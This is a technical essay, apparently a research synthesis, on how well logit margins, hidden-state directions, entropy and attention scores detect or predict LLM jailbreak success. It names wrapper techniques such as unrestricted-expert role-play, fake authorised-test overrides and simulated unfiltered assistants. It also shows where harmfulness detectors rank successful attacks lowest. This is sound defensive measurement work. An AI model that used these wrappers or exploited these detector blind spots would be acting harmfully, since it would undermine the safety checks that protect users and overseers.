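Zhao and colleagues also showed that intervening on harmfulness and intervening on refusal have different effects. They gave models a harmless instruction, asked whether it could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave much of the internal signal of harm in place. If that happens on Qwen, a projection that mostly reflects harm could stay high while the margin moves towards compliance, and the expected correlation would disappear.

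The topic of the prompts is another possible confound. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) raises it for directions built from 11 sets of prompts that call for non-compliance. A language model labelled the topic of each prompt, and the most common of the 18 topics, violence and weapons, accounted for only 12% of the prompts. A single topic is therefore unlikely to define a direction, although a fuller check would compare these topics with those of the benign prompts. Park and colleagues used paired harmful and benign prompts, which should help if the pairs share a topic.

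The objection is weaker than it seems. Every attempt in the twelve conditions contains a harmful request, so a correlation among these attempts can't come simply from the difference between harmful and benign prompts. It could still come from differences in how harmful the requests are or in how well a wrapper hides the harm.

### Several traits and several methods

Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the score. Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they share a method. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

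One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. When classmates rated one another, ratings for courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. This pattern suggests that classmates gave the children they liked high marks for everything. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

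Campbell and Fiske place reliability, shown by agreement between very similar methods, on a continuum with validity, shown by agreement between very different ones. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies economists' survey methods to language models, accordingly calls agreement between estimators a weak test when they all use the same raw data. Changing the question was a harder test. One of Anthropic's Haiku models gave median answers of at most $1,650 a year when asked for the most tax it would accept, but it accepted $3,000 every time in a yes-or-no vote.

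A logit margin and a projection differ more than two estimators run on one data set, but they are far from independent. Later layers add their updates to the middle layer's hidden state, and the model computes its logits from the result. The response text also affects both scores. Once the model has written "I cannot", those words influence both the next hidden state and the next logits. On Llama, the margin usually moved one step before the projection, which Park and colleagues attribute to the chosen token feeding back into the model. Only the correlation at step 0 is unaffected by the response text, and averaging it with four later correlations hides its size.

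The strong agreement on Llama shows that the hand-written word lists pick up a distinction that also exists in the middle of the network, which would be unlikely if the words were irrelevant, but it doesn't show that this distinction is refusal. The reversal on Qwen is even harder to interpret, because the margin, the direction or both could be at fault, and we can't tell which from two scores. Agreement between the scores also doesn't track how well they predict success. On Gemma, the two scores predict it equally well over the whole response, although their early correlations are modest.

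Campbell and Fiske complained that most published evidence consisted of fragments, often two methods applied to a single trait. The comparison of margin and projection is a fragment of this kind. A fuller design could add harmfulness as a second trait, using the question from Zhao and colleagues' experiment:

| Method | Refusal | Harmfulness of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Output logits | Compliance words minus refusal words | "Certainly" minus "No", after asking whether the prompt could cause harm |
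| Hidden states | Direction from answered to refused prompts | Direction from harmless to harmful prompts |
| Text | A judge's label for the response | A person's rating of the request |

The prompts would need to include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, because otherwise harmfulness and refusal would hardly vary separately. If the margin measures refusal, it should correlate more strongly with the other two refusal scores than with any harmfulness score, including the one computed from logits, which shares its method. If it doesn't, a high correlation with a hidden-state direction doesn't justify calling it a refusal score. Luo and colleagues found harmfulness scores that rank successful attacks below failed ones, so confusing harmfulness with refusal can reverse a prediction.

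The published results suggest that the margin responds to things other than refusal. Park and colleagues report that its sign on benign prompts mainly reflects the prompt's format. The margin averaged over the response is negative for benign requests with a GCG suffix on three of the four models, and positive for benign requests in the multi-turn attack on all four. On one set of 60 Llama attempts, entropy, which uses no word list, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.932 for the mean margin. That set contains few successes, so the gap is too small to show that the word list adds much there.

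### Raw margins have no common scale

Before the response begins, benign requests in the multi-turn attack have an average margin of 6.4 on Llama and 12.9 on Qwen. Harmful requests on Qwen average at least 7.1 under every attack. A margin of 6.5 is therefore typical of a benign request on Llama but below average for a harmful one on Qwen.

The same margin can mean different things in different models, partly because of how the score is computed. The margin is a difference, so adding a constant to every logit leaves it unchanged, but doubling every logit doubles it. Models differ in how widely they spread their logits and in how likely they make each listed word in ordinary text. Tokenizers also affect the score, because the margin averages the ten highest logits from each list, and the same 47 phrases become 51 refusal tokens and 52 compliance tokens on Llama but 36 and 40 on Mistral.

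Zero is also an arbitrary boundary. In a test on 60 Llama attempts, extending the compliance list raised the average margin over the response from −1.44 to 0.52. The AUROC hardly changed (0.971 to 0.964), since raising all the scores together doesn't alter their order. The crossing time would be much less stable, because it depends on where zero lies.

A filter that uses the same raw threshold on every model can have very different effects on each. Park and colleagues tested a rule that stops any response whose margin hasn't fallen below zero within five steps. It wrongly stopped 46% of benign requests in attack wrappers, so they changed the rule to stop a response only if the margin before the response was also below 6.3. On Mistral, false stops fell only from 45.6% to 44.4%, because benign prompts there have average margins between 3.1 and 5.3 and nearly all of them still met the condition.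 On Qwen, false stops fell from 47.8% to zero, but many real attacks also start above 6.3, so the rule's reduction in the attack success rate shrank from 40.6 percentage points to 16.1.

### Relative position

Each coordinate on the map that Park and colleagues draw is a relative position (RP) between two reference averages. Let *s* be the average margin of successful attacks, *h* the average of all harmful attempts, and *b* the average of benign requests in the same wrapper. Then

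RP = (*s* − *h*) / (*b* − *h*)

An RP of 0 means that successful attacks look like the average harmful attempt, and an RP of 1 means that they look like benign requests. Multiplying all of a model's margins by a constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change RP. Differences of scale and offset between models therefore do not affect it, just as the point halfway between freezing and boiling is the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

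The attack success rate also enters the formula, because *h* includes the successes. If *a* is the success rate and *f* is the average margin of failed attacks,

*h* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Subtracting this from *s* gives

*s* − *h* = (1 − *a*) × (*s* − *f*)

So the numerator shrinks as attacks succeed more often, even if the difference between successes and failures stays the same. At a success rate of 80%, the numerator is only a fifth of that difference.

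DeepInception on Llama, for example, has 33 successes and 27 failures. Over the whole response, harmful attempts average −0.11 and benign requests 0.72, a gap of 0.83. The published RP is 0.84, so successful attacks must average −0.11 + 0.84 × 0.83 = 0.59. With a success rate of 55%, the failures must average −0.96, which is 1.55 below the successes. Multiplying 1.55 by the failure rate of 0.45 gives 0.70, and dividing that by 0.83 gives the published RP of 0.84.

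Before the response, the same condition has an RP of 0.35. By this measure, successful attacks start about a third of the way from the harmful average to the benign one, and over the response they are most of the way there. The map is designed to show this contrast between the two coordinates.

Now suppose the attack succeeded 90% of the time, with the same averages for successes and failures. The harmful average would rise to 0.43 and RP would fall from 0.84 to 0.54. RP would fall only because the attack worked more often, but an evaluator comparing the two figures might think the attack worked differently on the model.

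The researchers present this shrinkage as deliberate, since the success rate itself is most informative when attacks usually succeed. They also write that a condition with no reliable displacement may still contain a safety signal that the map misses. But their statement that (1 − *a*) bounds the displacement is true only of the numerator. The denominator contains *h* and changes too. Let *x* be the relative position with failed attacks in place of all harmful attempts, (*s* − *f*) / (*b* − *f*). Then

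RP = (1 − *a*) × *x* / (1 − *a* × *x*)

When *x* is between 0 and 1, RP is smaller than *x*, as intended. When *x* is above 1, RP is larger than *x* at low success rates. GCG on Llama has an *x* of 3.08 for the whole response and a success rate of 8.3%, which gives an RP of 3.80. If the success rate rose to about 32% and the three averages stayed the same, the denominator would reach zero and RP would have no finite value.

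### Changing the reference points

The map also depends on which averages serve as references. Park and colleagues use the larger of the two coordinates to describe whether an attack's effect shows mainly before the response or during it. When they averaged only failed attacks instead of all harmful attempts, the larger coordinate changed in 1 of the 12 conditions. It changed in 5 when they used one pair of references for each model, pooled over its attacks.

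Those five include two of the three conditions in which the researchers had found a reliable effect located mainly before the response. The third, the multi-turn attack on Llama, keeps its label by 0.90 to 0.89, based on three successful attacks. The researchers call these labels compact summaries rather than causes.

The distances on the map are also sensitive to the choice of references. DeepInception on Llama and on Qwen are 0.57 apart, but this falls to 0.48 when failed attacks serve as the harmful reference and rises to 2.31 when references are pooled by model. The two conditions differ under all three choices, but the size of the difference depends mostly on which references are used.

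In some conditions the two references are almost equal or in the wrong order. For DeepInception on Mistral, the harmful and benign averages before the response differ by only 0.06, and switching to failed attacks moves the coordinate from −0.18 to −3.10. For GCG on Mistral and Qwen, the average margin over the response is lower for benign requests than for harmful ones. Successful GCG attacks on Mistral favor compliance words more than the average attempt, as expected, but their coordinate is negative.

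Park and colleagues reply that the right reference depends on the question being asked. Failed attacks alone make an unstable reference when nearly every attack succeeds, and benign prompts without the wrapper would no longer control for its format. Both points are fair, but they also mean that a distance between two models can't be interpreted without knowing which references produced it.

### Success rates must be comparable too

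Relative position depends on which attempts count as successes, so it has the same problems as comparisons of attack success rates. For those comparisons, Chouldechova and colleagues require that the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and that they measure them accurately.

One comparison that fails the first condition reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG on Llama 2 13B. The GCG figure used one response per request, while the Generation Exploitation figure used the best of 392. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Park and colleagues avoid this mistake by generating one greedy response per attempt and using the same judge throughout.

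Using the same judge doesn't satisfy the second condition if the judge makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often labelled a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. Such errors would move successes and failures between the averages in the formula and shift the model's position on the map. When Park and colleagues switched to HarmBench's classifier as the judge, their description of a condition stayed the same in 10 of 12 cases. When they switched to GPT-4o, it stayed the same in 8 of 11.

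The comparison also depends on how success is defined. A margin between compliance and refusal words suits the loosest definition that Wu and colleagues describe, which counts any answer that isn't a refusal. If one model refuses harmful requests and another answers them with deliberately wrong instructions, the second may have the higher margin on every request while giving no more usable help.

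### One word list for four models

Rescaling can't help if the same words mean different things in different models. *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human psychological tests to language models, describes measurement invariance, the requirement that a test's items measure the same thing in each group. Weaker forms let the groups differ in their baseline, for instance, as long as the items relate to the underlying property in the same way. Relative position corrects for baseline and scale, but comparing it across models still requires that relation to be the same in each.

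Park and colleagues examined the relation by projecting words from their lists onto each model's refusal direction. In the table, 100 means a word lies as far as possible towards its intended side, and 50 means it is in the middle of the vocabulary.

| Word | Intended side | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | Refusal | 86 | 100 | 66 | 99 |
| harmful | Refusal | 91 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
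| dangerous | Refusal | 65 | 100 | 77 | 99 |
| Sorry | Refusal | 89 | 89 | 61 | 50 |
| Sure | Compliance | 90 | 38 | 51 | 47 |
| Step | Compliance | 90 | 44 | 96 | 79 |
| Below | Compliance | 51 | 99 | 93 | 96 |
| Procedure | Compliance | 97 | 49 | 71 | 34 |

"Sure" is a good compliance word on Llama but useless on the other three models. On Gemma, the three words about harm are at 99, but "Sorry", a refusal word unrelated to harm, is exactly in the middle, so Gemma's direction looks more like a harmfulness direction than a refusal direction. Qwen doesn't stand out as the worst model in this table, so these eight words don't explain why its correlations were reversed.

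The lists also leave out some typical openings. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports "As" as a typical opening for refusals on Qwen3-8B and "The" as one for answers on Llama, but neither word is on the lists. This only suggests where the lists might fall short, because the margin study used the earlier Qwen2.5 and different questions.

Park and colleagues defend the list with a robustness test in which five versions of it, including one with only five entries, had nearly the same AUROC. But they ran the test on Llama, where the margin already worked well, and on a set with few successful jailbreaks, so it can't show that the list is adequate for Qwen.

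They also used a program to find words that were much more common in successful attacks than in other responses. The resulting word lists had an average AUROC of about 0.66 when tested on a different model, against 0.97 on the model they were learned from. The lowest result was 0.52, from Qwen to Llama. This weak transfer is weaker evidence against the margin than it may seem, because the lists score finished text and consist largely of subject words, such as "phishing" and "rootkit" for successful attacks and "sleep" and "cooking" for other responses. The other responses included answers to benign requests, so the program could do well by separating harmful subjects from harmless ones.

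The researchers chose general words so that one list would work across conditions, and they accept that it isn't the best list for any single condition. They suggest two later improvements, which are separate lists for each model or language and tests that remove one token at a time. Howard and colleagues show one way to build such lists. They collected each model's refusals that a standard phrase list had missed, extracted the openings, and kept only those that rarely began other answers.

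Using the same word list for every model keeps the instrument fixed but does not guarantee that it measures the same thing in each. Translators of psychological tests face the same choice, and they change the words to preserve what the test measures. An evaluator could likewise tune a separate list for each model on labelled refusals and answers, then check on new prompts that the lists separate refusals from answers equally well across models. As a control, Weng and colleagues repeat the measurement with 16 matched vocabularies unrelated to refusal. In their post-trained models, the MLPs' shift towards refusal words was typically about four times as large as the shift towards the control words. If a list failed this control test on Qwen but passed it on Llama, that would be a reason not to compare the two models' margins.

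## What full logits already reveal about hidden states, and what earlier layers add

On Qwen, Park and colleagues' regression on hidden states predicted jailbreak success much better than their logit margin did. If the regression used the last layer, someone with the full logits but no access to activations could also have found that information, because the full logits contain almost everything in the final hidden state.

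### Solving for the final hidden state

A model computes its logits by multiplying the final hidden state *h* by an output matrix *W*, which has one row for each vocabulary token:

ℓ = *Wh*

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models normalise the last layer's vector before this step, so *h* here means the normalised vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, *W* has about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns, which gives 128,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns. If *W* has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, the equations have exactly one solution:

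*h* = (*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹*W*ᵀℓ

Take a toy model with a two-number hidden state and a vocabulary of four tokens. Let the hidden state be (2, −1).

| Token | Row of *W* | Logit | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | (1, 0) | 2 | −1.42 |
| Sorry | (0, 1) | −1 | −4.42 |
| The | (1, 1) | 1 | −2.42 |
| I | (1, −1) | 3 | −0.42 |

Here *W*ᵀ*W* is 3 times the identity matrix and *W*ᵀℓ is (6, −3), so the formula gives back (2, −1). The first two logits would have been enough, because the logit for "The" is always the sum of those for "Sure" and "Sorry", and the logit for "I" is always their difference. Only two of the four logits can therefore vary freely.

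*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the same structure in real language models. The logits lie in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as the hidden state, however large the vocabulary is. The same limit applies to the output probabilities.

### What the recovery loses

The softmax function subtracts the same constant from every logit, but subtracting one log-probability from another cancels it. In the example, "Sure" minus "I" is −1, which is the second number of the hidden state. "Sorry" minus "I" is −4, which is twice the second number (−2) minus the first number, so the first number must be 2. The method fails only if some change in the hidden state would raise every logit equally, which wouldn't affect the output probabilities.

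Normalisation removes the length of the last layer's vector, so a probe that reads the vector before normalisation could use that length, while a logit score could not.

Some models also cap their logits. Gemma 2 replaces each logit ℓ with 30 × tanh(ℓ/30), so a logit of 20 becomes about 17.5. The cap preserves the order of the logits and is invertible, but it makes the logits a nonlinear function of the hidden state.

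Finite precision causes further loss of information. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values around 20 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can hide a small change in the hidden state, particularly if the change barely affects any logit. Having many more equations than unknowns reduces this loss because the rounding errors partly cancel.

The formula requires *W*, which developers of closed models don't publish, but a trained classifier doesn't need it. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that log-probabilities give the final hidden state up to an unknown linear transformation. For a state with 4,096 numbers, 4,097 log-probabilities are enough if the chosen tokens' rows of *W* are sufficiently independent. Nazir and colleagues got better results with 100 extra tokens chosen at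 random, probably because some rows are nearly combinations of others. A linear classifier can absorb the unknown transformation into its weights. If training penalizes large weights, the classifier may still differ somewhat from one trained directly on the hidden state, because the same prediction can require larger weights in one representation than in the other.

### What a logit summary throws away

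The full logits can distinguish hidden states that have the same margin between "Sure" and "Sorry". In the toy model, one hidden state gives a margin of 3 and makes "I" the most likely token. Another, (5, 2), also gives a margin of 3, but its logits for "Sure", "Sorry", "The" and "I" are 5, 2, 7 and 3, so the most likely token is "The". On Llama-3.1-8B, "I" is a typical opening for refusals and "The" for answers.

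With fixed words, a logit margin is a linear probe on the final hidden state. Its weights are the average row of *W* for the compliance words minus the average row for the refusal words. Park and colleagues use the ten highest logits on each list, so the words can change at each step. The word lists still determine the margin's direction, while a trained probe can use any combination of the state's 4,096 dimensions.

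Apart from the small losses above, a probe on the last layer can beat a margin at the same position only if the margin leaves out useful information, the probe gains from its training labels, or both. These causes are connected because finding out which direction to keep usually takes labels. Neither is an advantage of access to hidden states, since the same labels could train a classifier on the full logits.

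Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much different summaries discard. They showed images of simple objects to three vision-language models and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the image from the hidden states or logits behind the first word of the answer. All versions of an image stayed in the same data split, so the probes couldn't succeed by remembering images. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

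| Input to the probe | Accuracy on target's colour | Accuracy on target's size | Average error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| 500 to 600 logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The two-logit probe used essentially the logits for "Yes" and "No", much as a logit margin uses those for compliance and refusal words. Its accuracy on colour was close to chance, but a probe given several hundred logits did as well as one on the best hidden layer. When Fedzechkina and colleagues hid all but the 20 highest logits for each question, colour accuracy fell to 0.48. Comparing the best hidden layer with only the two-logit probe would greatly overestimate the value of access to hidden states.

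The hidden states kept a clearer lead in counting other objects unrelated to the question. A middle layer usually did best, although the last layer was typically comparable. These experiments involve one-word answers about images, so they don't show how much a middle layer adds to jailbreak prediction.

### Information that is present but hard to use

Hidden states offer more than full logits only through earlier layers and other token positions, and even that advantage depends on what counts as "more". *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, even after training. In exact arithmetic, that one hidden state therefore identifies the whole prompt, so someone with the model could recover the prompt, run it again and obtain every hidden state at every layer.

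Someone who identified the prompt from the final state could then run the model with greedy decoding to get the response. The final state therefore contains enough information to predict jailbreak success perfectly for a judge that always gives the same response the same label. No ordinary probe could extract that information, because it would have to do the equivalent of both steps.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute. Let *V* be the set of classifiers that the observer may use, *X* the input and *Y* the label. The usable information from *X* to *Y* is

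*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average value of −log *p* that any classifier in *V* can reach, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the same quantity when the classifier cannot see *X*. If *V* contains every possible classifier, the definition becomes Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

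Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a jailbreak succeeds exactly when the two have the same sign. The hidden state determines success completely, so its mutual information with success is one bit. But logistic regression on the two numbers does no better than guessing, so the information it can use is zero. If another layer stores the product of the two numbers, logistic regression on that layer can get arbitrarily close to the full bit.

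Processing can never increase Shannon's mutual information, but it can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues compare this with decrypting a message. An observer with unlimited computing power could get the same information from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but people and ordinary classifiers can use only the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same point to language data, where features can make existing information easier to use without creating any.

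A middle layer might likewise represent a wrapped request in a form that a linear probe can read, before later layers turn it into predictions about the next word. If so, a probe on that layer would have a practical advantage over a linear classifier on the logits, even though the logits also contain the information. The advantage might shrink or disappear with a more flexible classifier and enough data to train it. Xu and colleagues' error bounds show that a richer set of classifiers generally needs more examples before its usable information can be estimated reliably.

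*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional usable information, which is how much one representation adds once another is available. To estimate it for jailbreaks, an evaluator could train one classifier on the final hidden state and another on the final and middle states together, using the same labels and test data for both. The second classifier's improvement over the first would estimate how much the middle layer adds for that kind of classifier.

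### The same entropy score at different layers

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) came close to a matched comparison by computing the same summaries at eight layers. They used the logit lens, which multiplies an earlier layer's hidden state by the model's output matrix as though it were the final state, giving a provisional distribution over next tokens. They then computed the entropy of this distribution at each position in the prompt.

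They then reduced each sequence of entropies to one number. Some of these scores ignore order, such as the mean and the maximum. Others measure a trend, such as monotonicity, which is the share of token-to-token steps at which entropy moves in the direction they associated with harmful prompts. They estimated that direction on separate data and kept it fixed for each model. It was downward for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but upward for Gemma-7B.

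The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the harmless ones from UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six pairs of harmful and harmless sets.

| Score | Model | First layer | About 40% depth | About 69% | About 82% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Llama | 0.577 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.865 |
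| | Qwen | 0.750 | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.944 | 0.929 |
| | Gemma | 0.545 | 0.680 | 0.759 | 0.695 | 0.656 |
| Mean entropy | Llama | 0.595 | 0.725 | 0.663 | 0.738 | 0.912 |
| | Qwen | 0.676 | 0.703 | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.919 |
| | Gemma | 0.589 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.570 | 0.638 |
| Maximum entropy | Llama | 0.930 | 0.603 | 0.712 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| | Qwen | 0.819 | 0.662 | 0.665 | 0.684 | 0.652 |
| | Gemma | 0.742 | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.844 |

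Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in intermediate layers and weakens at the last one. This is true of monotonicity, although the drop on Qwen is tiny. But they also note that mean entropy is highest at the last layer on Llama and Qwen.

Someone limited to the last layer could choose a different summary. Mean entropy at that layer scores 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, while monotonicity peaks at 0.947 and 0.944 at an earlier layer. On Gemma, maximum entropy scores 0.844 at the last layer and 0.860 at its best layer. Earlier layers add at most a few hundredths here, and part of that gain may be chance, because the peaks are the best of eight layers.

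These layer averages need some caution because the paper reports monotonicity on Gemma's last layer as 0.567 in the main text but 0.656 in the appendix, the source of the table. Reversing any AUROC below 0.5 before averaging would explain the difference and would also have inflated the table's lower figures.

The last-layer entropies, and therefore the scores, may also differ from those of the model's real output, because the paper's formula omits the normalisation before the output matrix and the code may omit it too. The researchers acknowledge that the logit lens can distort predictions at intermediate layers, because hidden states there aren't in the form the output matrix was trained to decode.

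The labels in this study show whether a prompt came from a collection of harmful requests. They don't identify wrapped attacks or successful ones, and Nikolenko and colleagues explicitly leave jailbreak success out of scope. The Llama and Gemma versions were also base models, without post-training. The results therefore concern harmful intent at most.

The entropy scores may not even reflect intent. On Llama, maximum entropy reaches 0.930 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. Differences in wording could produce that result, and so could differences in length, since a longer prompt has more positions where entropy can be high. The researchers list comparisons with simple length, topic and vocabulary baselines as future work.

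### Difficult benign prompts reverse the score

A harder test used JailbreakBench's benign prompts, which resemble harmful requests in topic and phrasing, such as one asking how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. With these as the harmless set, monotonicity at about 69% depth fell from 0.941 to 0.348 on Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 on Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.436 on Gemma. When these prompts were compared with StrongREJECT's harmful requests, monotonicity was only 0.090 on Llama and 0.123 on Qwen.

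With an AUROC of 0.090, the score separated the two groups well, but in the wrong direction. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the failure to overlap between the groups, but overlap would explain an AUROC near 0.5, not one this low. The score must have been tracking some property that was stronger in harmful prompts than in ordinary chat requests, and stronger still in JailbreakBench's benign prompts.

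Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, found a similar dependence on the benign set with a different internal measure, attention entropy, which describes how widely a model's attention heads spread their weight over earlier tokens. Across ten models, it often separated harmful requests almost perfectly from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It separated them much less well from a set of general harmless instructions, with an AUROC near or below 0.5 at many layers. A middle-layer score that looks excellent against mathematics problems may therefore capture little about harm.

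### Attention entropy and next-token entropy

Dang and colleagues also compared attention entropy with output-only scores. Their paper is mainly about a defence that uses attention entropy to decide how strongly to alter a layer's updates, but they left the models unmodified for this comparison. They recorded up to 32 tokens of greedy output from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 650 attack prompts and 550 benign ones. The attacks came from seven sources, and the benign prompts from XSTest and a similar set, OKTest.

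They set each threshold so that at most 5% of benign training examples would trigger an alert at any point in the 32 steps. They kept identical prompts and requests in the same cross-validation fold. The table gives the average share of attack prompts caught by each step.

| Score | Before the first token | By step 4 | By step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 45.5% | 75.1% |
| Next-token entropy | 4.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% |
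| One minus the highest token probability | 2.7% | 4.9% | 14.8% |

The gap is very large, but it doesn't measure the value of earlier layers because the two scores summarize different things. Attention entropy combines many heads and up to eight recent positions, while next-token entropy comes from one position at a time. On Qwen, the researchers read attention entropy from layer 28, the model's last, so any advantage there can't come from reading an earlier layer. Access to other positions may matter more, since attention patterns reveal how the current token relates to earlier ones.

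Next-token entropy is also a poor proxy for what full logits can reveal. Candogan and colleagues caught most attacks of familiar kinds using 250 log-probabilities from the first five positions. A single entropy threshold relies on attacks moving entropy in one direction, but some attacks make a model less certain of its first token and others make it more certain. Dang and colleagues had this problem with their accumulated attention score. It caught almost no attacks in its intended direction, while a version with the direction aligned to the data caught 77.3% by step 32.

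A positive label in this comparison means that a prompt came from an attack dataset, whether or not the attack worked. In the paper's main tests, when the models had no defense, an average of 38% of attacks failed on Llama, 41% on Qwen and 30% on Gemma.

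## An audit in which harmfulness scores ranked successful attacks last

A score that separates attack prompts from benign ones may still give its lowest values to the attacks that work. To test for this, Luo and colleagues compared scores trained to recognise harmful requests with what the models then wrote. On Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones for each of the five internal signals they used.

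### Each request with and without a wrapper

The audit uses 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench. Each appears twice, once as plain text and once in one of five wrappers:

- a fictional role-play with an unrestricted expert
- a claim that an authorised test overrides normal refusals
- a request to simulate an assistant without safety filters
- a compliant opening sentence for the model to continue
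- an academic research pretext

The researchers used each wrapper for 20 harmful and 20 benign requests, so detecting the wrapper doesn't help a score separate harmful requests from benign ones.

Luo and colleagues compute their main score from attention weights, which set how much each token position draws on each earlier one. Reading these weights takes the same access as reading hidden states. Attention-based detectors often read positions that depend on the prompt, so a wrapper changes both the text and where the detector measures. Luo and colleagues avoided this by inserting three learned vectors at a fixed place in the system prompt, before the user's message. They measured how much attention the final prompt position gives to those vectors in each of 20 attention heads (each layer has many heads, which compute separate sets of weights). A set of small decision trees turns the 20 numbers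 into a score between 0 and 1.

They fitted the vectors and the trees to 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a separate dataset, and used no success labels. The inserted vectors could change the model's answers, so they left them out when generating responses. Llama answered each original prompt with greedy decoding, up to 256 tokens, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the responses.

### Good at intent, reversed on outcomes

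Wrapping the harmful requests raised the number of harmful responses from 5 to 27 out of 100. The score's AUROC for harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still fairly good. But among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, its AUROC for attack success was only 0.220, with a 95% interval of 0.109 to 0.343. Pairing each of the 27 successes with each of the 73 failures gives 1,971 pairs, and the success had the higher score in only about 434 of them.

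The two AUROCs can differ this much because the first compares harmful requests with benign ones and the second compares harmful requests with each other. If every attack scored above every benign prompt, and every successful attack scored below every failed one, the first AUROC would be 1 and the second would be 0.

The paired design also allows a comparison of scores with and without the wrapper. The effects that Luo and colleagues publish imply that wrapping lowered the average score for harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised it for benign ones by about 0.03. The size of the change was a weak guide to which attacks succeeded. Llama refused 95 of the harmful requests in plain form, and 23 of those succeeded in a wrapper. Ranking the 95 by their change in score gave an AUROC of 0.421, close to chance, compared with 0.254 for the wrapped score itself.

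The reversal also appeared on the plain harmful requests, before any wrapping, with an AUROC for success of 0.128, although only five of these requests succeeded. Llama may answer milder requests more readily, and milder requests would also tend to get lower harmfulness scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because a higher score on the wrapped request was still associated with failure after the researchers controlled for the plain request's score, its outcome and the wrapper.

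Differences between wrappers account for part of the result. Two of the five wrappers produced 21 of the 27 successes, and only 15% of the success–failure pairs share a wrapper. Among those pairs, the AUROC was 0.323 (interval 0.178 to 0.472), compared with 0.220 across all pairs. The reversal therefore holds within wrappers but is weaker there.

A wrapper also adds text that competes for attention. The added text reduced total attention on the system prompt region from 0.383 to 0.225, which could lower the score regardless of the request. When the researchers divided by that total and retrained the classifier, the AUROC was 0.351, still reliably below 0.5, but competition for attention may explain some of the reversal.

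### Intent labels against outcome labels

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with four other internal scores, all trained on the same BeaverTails labels, and with Llama Guard's classification of the prompt alone.

| Score | Intent AUROC, plain | Intent AUROC, wrapped | Outcome AUROC, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to learned vectors | 0.936 | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Attention to rare tokens in the same place | 0.961 | 0.760 | 0.195 |
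| Attention to the same place, nothing inserted | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Attention to the whole system prompt | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.145 |
| Refusal logits at every layer | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.507 |

All five internal scores reverse the ranking, with intervals entirely below 0.5, so neither the inserted vectors nor the use of attention can explain the reversal. Llama Guard's score of 0.507 implies that it flagged 99 of the 100 wrapped requests as harmful, which left nearly all of them tied. The researchers adapted two of the scores loosely from published detectors and warn that the results don't show how the original detectors would perform.

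The refusal-logit score is the closest of these to an output-only method, but it still needs hidden states. It applies the logit lens at every layer, takes the difference between the average logits of eight refusal words and six affirmative words, and passes the values to a classifier trained on intent. Harmful requests in the training data presumably raise the logits of the refusal words, so the classifier learns to treat high refusal logits as a sign of harm. A wrapped request that still raises those logits gets a high harm score, but the attack fails because the model refuses. This probably explains why the score's ranking is reversed.

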